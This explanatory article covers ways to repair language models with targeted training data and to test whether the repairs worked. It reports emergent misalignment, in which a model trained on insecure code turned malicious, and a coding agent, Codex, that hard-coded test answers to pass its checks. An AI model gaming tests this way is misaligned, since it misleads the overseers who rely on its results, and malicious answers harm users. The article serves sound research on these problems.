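The team then trained three versions of a 2-billion-parameter model on equal amounts of text. One received only documents, another also received 25,000 questions that targeted its weaknesses, and the third received 25,000 questions chosen at random. The team tested all three on 5,000 new questions.

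| Training data | Average grade, 0 to 5 | Average log probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | 2.159 | −1.8189 |
| Documents and random questions | 2.206 | −1.7417 |
| Documents and targeted questions | 2.217 | −1.7304 |

Random questions alone produced 81% of the improvement in the grades and 87% of the improvement in log probability. Targeted questions may have given a real but very small advantage. In a direct comparison, the model with targeted questions did better on 51.6% of the test questions. Assuming there were no ties, the 95% confidence interval for that share is about 50.2% to 53.0%, which does not account for differences between training runs.

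Targeting was also expensive because the team had to generate and grade eight answers to every candidate question, including those that turned out not to expose a weakness. Random selection skips this step, so the same budget would buy more training questions. The team concludes that targeting needs more testing at larger scales.

The amount of data may partly explain why targeting helped more in CRAFT's experiments. If 5% of the questions in a field concern a model's weaknesses, a random set of 1,000 would include about 50 such questions, which may be too few to help, while a set of 25,000 would include about 1,250. Targeting should therefore matter most when examples are scarce. But the two studies also differ in the models, the stage of training and the type of diagnosis. Repeating CRAFT's comparison with 5,000 and 25,000 examples would test this explanation.

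Atreja and colleagues made a third comparison using school mathematics problems. Some of the problems in the model's logs contained typing errors or irrelevant text, and others were "poisoned" with changes, such as false premises, that made the original answer wrong. The researchers gave every training example a correct answer so that they could measure the effect of choosing different examples separately from the effect of label quality. They tested the trained models on 572 problems.

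| Training data for Qwen3-8B | All problems | Noisy problems | Clean problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 49.4% | 66.3% |
| All logged problems, 40% of them poisoned | 64.4% | 55.1% | 76.9% |
| Logged problems and random clean ones | 68.5% | 58.6% | 81.7% |
| Clean problems only | 71.2% | 62.6% | 82.5% |
| Problems chosen by Pioneer Agent | 72.2% | 61.7% | 86.2% |

Pioneer Agent scored 3.7 points higher than the version trained on logged problems and random clean ones. But that version still trained on the poisoned problems, so the difference reflects both removing bad examples and choosing good ones. Training only on clean problems, without diagnosing any failures, came within one point of Pioneer Agent, or about six problems out of 572, and did slightly better on the noisy problems. In this experiment, most of the gain seems to have come from keeping bad examples out.

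### Reversing unwanted conduct

A model can also behave badly even when it has the knowledge it needs. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment* because the training examples included no such answers.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's activations into many *features*, each of which tends to respond to a recognizable kind of content. They found that several features became more active after the harmful training. The most important one responded strongly to the words of morally questionable characters, so they called it a "toxic persona" feature.

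They tested this explanation by changing the feature directly. Strengthening it in a normal model produced malicious answers, while weakening it in a misaligned model made such answers less common. The feature's activity also helped predict which models would be misaligned.

The researchers repaired the models by training them further on harmless examples, and a few hundred were enough. In one case, 120 examples of secure code eliminated the malicious answers on their test. Harmless examples from a different subject also worked, which suggests the repair did more than replace one coding habit with another.

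The feature helps explain why so few examples were enough. If the malicious answers depended largely on one persona, weakening it in any subject could improve the model's behavior in others, whereas thousands of separate habits would probably each have needed their own examples.

But the researchers did not need the feature to choose the examples. Anyone who knew that the model had trained on insecure code could have thought of using secure code, and ordinary correct answers worked too. The explanation helped the researchers search for the cause and check for it, but contributed little to their choice of training data. To test whether it could help more with that choice, researchers could select examples by how much they weaken the feature, then compare the effect of training on them with that of training on the same number of ordinary harmless examples.

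## Testing whether the repair worked

A repaired model may get the original case right because it learned what it lacked, because it memorized the answer, or because any extra training would have produced the same improvement. It may also have become worse at something else. To tell these outcomes apart, developers need to ask four questions, each with its own data.

| Question | Data | Models to compare |
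|---|---|---|
| Is the original error gone? | The case that prompted the repair | Original and repaired |
| Are unseen cases of the same kind correct? | A held-out set for the gap | Original and repaired |
| Has anything else broken? | A regression set of cases from the model's other work | Original and repaired |
| Did the diagnosis matter? | The held-out set again, with a control model trained on the same amount of undirected data | Repaired and control |

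Davis tested the repair by rerunning the failed consultation, and the ripple-down rules method also checks repairs against stored cases. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) explain in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that a language model can answer the same case differently because of small rounding errors, which depend on the hardware and on which other requests the model is processing at the same time. Developers should therefore run the case several times before and after the repair.

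Testing a repair also requires checking the answer itself, because the absence of an error message is weak evidence that the answer is correct. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), language models translated problems into formal languages so that a computer could solve them. Of their 1,495 wrong outputs, 1,230 ran without an error.

### Dividing the cases before the diagnosis

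The final score has to come from different cases than the ones people used to diagnose the gap, because whoever writes the new training examples has the diagnostic cases in mind. ProDa used the same cases for both. Held-out cases lose some of their value even if someone only reads them, because what that person notices will influence the next batch of examples.

The *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a repair process that avoids this. Xiaomi-OCR-0 is a small model that reads text, tables and formulas in images of documents. Its developers look for images that other models read the same way but their own model reads differently from one attempt to the next. Before analyzing any errors, they randomly divide these images into a training group and a frozen validation group.

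The developers divide the images by source document, since two tables from the same document may share a font, a layout and much of their content. They keep near-duplicates of an image, and synthetic images based on it, in the same group as the original. They also keep the validation documents out of the ordinary training data in every round.

An AI agent then sorts the errors in the training group into recurring patterns, such as tables with merged cells, and generates new images with the same difficulty but different content. The developers train the model on a mix of these images and ordinary examples. They test it on the validation group and run a separate regression test for damage beyond the targeted patterns. Depending on the results, the agent keeps the new data, changes how it generates the images, or returns to the error analysis.

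This process tests whether a repair works on new documents and whether it harms other abilities. But the report does not compare the targeted images with the same number of undirected ones, so it is unclear how much the diagnosis contributed. The developers also note that the validation group is not an independent final test, because they use it to choose between repairs and decide when to stop.

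### An invented example with 200 questions

Suppose a language model often makes mistakes when converting times between cities. Its developers diagnose the gap, train the model on new examples, and test it on 200 held-out questions. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Repaired model right | Repaired model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original model right** | 88 | 12 |
| **Original model wrong** | 30 | 70 |

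Of the 200 answers, the repair corrected 30 and made 12 correct ones wrong, so the number of correct answers rose from 100 to 118, a net gain of 9 percentage points.

To find out whether chance could explain this gain, the developers can use McNemar's test, which considers only the 42 questions on which the result changed. If the two models were equally accurate, each change would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like a coin toss. With f fixes and b breaks, the test calculates:

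χ² = (f − b)² / (f + b) = (30 − 12)² / 42 = 7.71

A value this large would occur by chance about 0.5% of the time, or 0.8% if the coin-toss probabilities are calculated exactly. The repair therefore probably helped, but the 95% confidence interval for the gain is wide, from about 3 to 15 points.

Comparing the models question by question is important. If the developers treated 100 and 118 as scores on two unrelated sets of questions, the probability would be about 7%, and they might dismiss a real improvement. Kübler and colleagues calculate that in a typical comparison between a language model and a compressed version of it, ignoring the pairing overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2.

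The same test works for the regression set. Suppose the original model got 900 of 1,000 other questions right, and the repair made 40 of those answers wrong but corrected 25 others. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, but the *negative flip rate*, the share of previously correct answers that are now wrong, is 40 / 900, or 4.4%. If the developers test only for a decline, as Kübler and colleagues recommend, a result at least this bad would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

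*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no sign that works everywhere to predict which correct answers an update will break, so developers can't rely on one to find them. But developers can save money by leaving out questions whose results are unlikely to change. Kübler and colleagues removed almost half of the MMLU-Pro benchmark this way and kept most of the questions on which the models differed.

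### How much of the gain belongs to the diagnosis

Suppose the developers also train a control model on the same number of examples about randomly chosen topics, and it gains 7 points on the 200 held-out questions. It gets 114 right, compared with 118 for the repaired model. Most of the 9-point gain would have happened without a diagnosis, so the diagnosis could account for at most 2 points.

To test this 2-point difference, the developers have to compare the repaired model with the control, not with the original model as in the earlier test. Suppose the repaired model and the control differ on 36 questions, with the repaired model right on 20 and the control right on 16. Two equally good models would show a difference at least this large about 62% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +8 points, so the diagnosis may have helped considerably, done nothing or done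 some harm.

Detecting small differences requires a large test. If the true advantage were 2 points and the models still differed on 18% of questions, the developers would need about 3,500 questions for an 80% chance of detecting it. IndustryLLM's comparison used 5,000 and found only a slight advantage for targeted questions.

For a fair comparison, the control must differ from the repaired model only in the choice of training examples. Both should start from the same model and train with the same settings on the same number of examples, in the same format and from the same source. Training each model several times also helps, because McNemar's test compares two particular models and does not account for random variation between training runs.

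### What happens when developers reuse a test set

A held-out set becomes less reliable each time developers use it to choose a repair. Suppose they try 20 useless repairs on the same 200 questions, and each one changes 42 results at random. The average gain will be close to zero, but the best of the 20 will typically appear to gain about 6 percentage points.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated the problem using data with nothing to learn. They generated 20,000 cases, each with a random label and 10,000 random attributes, then used half for training and held out the rest. They selected 500 attributes that happened to correlate with the label in both halves and combined them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out cases, although its true accuracy was 50%. The held-out cases had helped to select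 the attributes, so they were no longer an independent test.

Their solution is to put a program between the developers and the held-out set. If the training and held-out scores are close, the program only confirms this. If they differ, it reports the held-out score with random noise added. It stops answering after a set number of these noisy reports. In the same experiment, the program prevented the false improvement.

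Reusing a test set does not always cause this much trouble. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents repeatedly improve models on eight tasks, each with a large validation set. When the agents saw only the overall score, their improvements held up on data not used in the search. The researchers then gave the agents the individual validation examples and told them to maximize the score at all costs. At 38 of the 102 points checked, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on unseen data.

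This is a particular risk for repairs based on explanations, because people have to read individual errors to diagnose them. An agent that can see the answers may also copy them. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* by Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), two coding agents wrote programs to identify Quran verses in speech transcripts and checked their work against a visible test set. OpenAI's Codex wrote 19 to 41 verse numbers into its program in each of its three runs, largely to memorize the answers to particular test cases. This stopped after the researchers made four changes at once, including adding a held-out set and hiding the expected answers.

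One precaution is to reveal only the overall pass rate on the held-out set, as the system in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) does. In its largest test, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. The paper presents this as evidence that the improvement generalizes, but the held-out gain amounts to only two cases.

Another precaution is to keep several test sets. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends using a new test set for each round and keeping the old one for validation. New tasks can expose problems that the old ones miss. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), a program that automatically improves AI agents did well on an initial set of tasks, but its changes gave little or no benefit on tasks added later.

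### Checking that the model uses the intended reason

Held-out cases won't expose a spurious reason if they contain the same misleading correlation as the training data. Developers can check for a spurious reason by changing the relevant and irrelevant features separately. For the black dogs and white cats, they could change only an animal's color in one set of pictures and replace only its face in another.

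| What the model relies on | When only the color changes | When only the face changes |
|---|---|---|
| Color | answer changes | answer stays the same |
| Face, as intended | answer stays the same | answer changes |
| Both, each enough to change the answer | answer changes | answer changes |
| Something else, such as the background | answer stays the same | answer stays the same |

Changing only the animal's color would not distinguish a model that uses the face from one that uses the background. If the developers repaired the model with recolored pictures, they should also test it on unedited photographs of white dogs and black cats, in case it has learned to recognize the editing.

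*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) takes a similar approach to language models that give in too easily when a user disagrees. It tests whether a model keeps a correct answer when the user objects without offering new information, and whether it changes a wrong answer when the user supplies relevant evidence. The paper finds that making models less willing to give in can also make them worse at responding to evidence, a problem that a test using only empty objections would miss.

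### Forgetting and replayed data

Training a neural network on new examples changes weights that the network also uses for other tasks. Researchers call the resulting loss of earlier abilities *forgetting*. The usual protection is replay, but recent studies differ widely on how much replay a model needs.

The lowest estimate comes from Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*. They trained models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text, and found that making 1% of the training mixture replay data was enough to prevent forgetting. They measured forgetting by the increase in *loss*, a score for how badly a model predicts text, on general web text. This formula describes their results:

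increase in loss = A × D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E

Here D is the amount of new text, N is the size of the model, p is the share of replay, and the other letters are constants that depend on the kind of text. More new text causes more forgetting, while a larger model or more replay reduces it. For mathematics problems, B is 9,135, so 1% replay reduces forgetting as much as making the model about 92 times larger. For court opinions, B is only 263, so 1% replay is equivalent to making it only 3.6 times larger.

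In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model on legal text, and even with 10% replay it lost 6.7 points on tests of its general abilities. Increasing the share to as much as 32% reduced forgetting, but the model also learned less of the new material. The two studies used different models, amounts of training and measures of forgetting, so neither percentage is a safe rule for every repair.

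Other results also suggest that too little replay can reduce accuracy. In *SuRe* (2025), a model that learned a series of tasks had a final accuracy of 73.4% with one randomly chosen old example for every two new ones, and 66.6% with one for every 16. LoRA reduces the computing resources needed for training by updating only a small set of added weights. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that models trained this way still forgot a lot, and that replaying data similar to the original training data reduced forgetting about threefold.

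The choice of replay data matters as well as the amount. In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026), 10% replay preserved much of what a model had learned about a group of people. Replay spread across the group worked better than the same amount concentrated on half of its members.

Thede and colleagues choose which old examples to replay by measuring how much the model has forgotten each one. They compare the model's current loss on the example with its loss before the new training. If the loss on an old example has risen by 0.3, from 2.0 to 2.3, and the loss on a new example is only 0.1 above what a model specialized in the new material can achieve, the old example takes priority. On the legal text, this reduced the drop in general abilities from 6.7 to 4.9 points, with about the same learning as 10% replay. The method requires training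 the specialized model first and scoring many examples that the main model never trains on.

Developers who don't have the original training data can have the model generate a substitute. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a small version of Llama to write code for designing computer chips. Before this training, they had the model generate ordinary text. During training, they penalized changes in its predictions on that text, which almost eliminated forgetting. Training on text from another model's dataset without the penalty made forgetting worse than using no replay.

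Replay can also help with the new task. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) found that replay raised the success rate of a web-browsing model by up to 4.5%. The control model must therefore receive the same replay as the repaired one, or a gain from replay may be mistaken for a gain from the diagnosis. The replay data must also exclude the questions in the regression set, or the model will train on the questions used to test it.

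### When to stop or reopen the diagnosis

Several results suggest that the diagnosis was wrong or incomplete:

- The original case is now right, but held-out cases of the same kind have not improved. The model may have memorized the answer, or the new examples may be too much alike.
- The held-out score has improved, but the answer still changes when only an irrelevant feature changes.
- Each round of repair breaks about as many similar cases as it fixes. The model may lack an attribute, as it did with the penguin and the sparrow.
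- Several different batches of correct examples have failed to help. The labels in the test may be wrong, or the model may be unable to learn the pattern.

Other results are reasons to stop this kind of repair:

- The control model does as well as the repaired one on a test large enough to detect a useful difference. Ordinary data is then the cheaper choice.
- The validation score keeps rising, but the score on a new test set does not.
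- The model can't learn the new material without forgetting something else, even with plenty of replay. Marek and colleagues observed this in small models that had already trained on enormous amounts of text and had little capacity left. A larger model may help, or a written correction that leaves the weights alone.
- The remaining errors are so rare that the developers can't collect enough of them to tell whether another repair worked.
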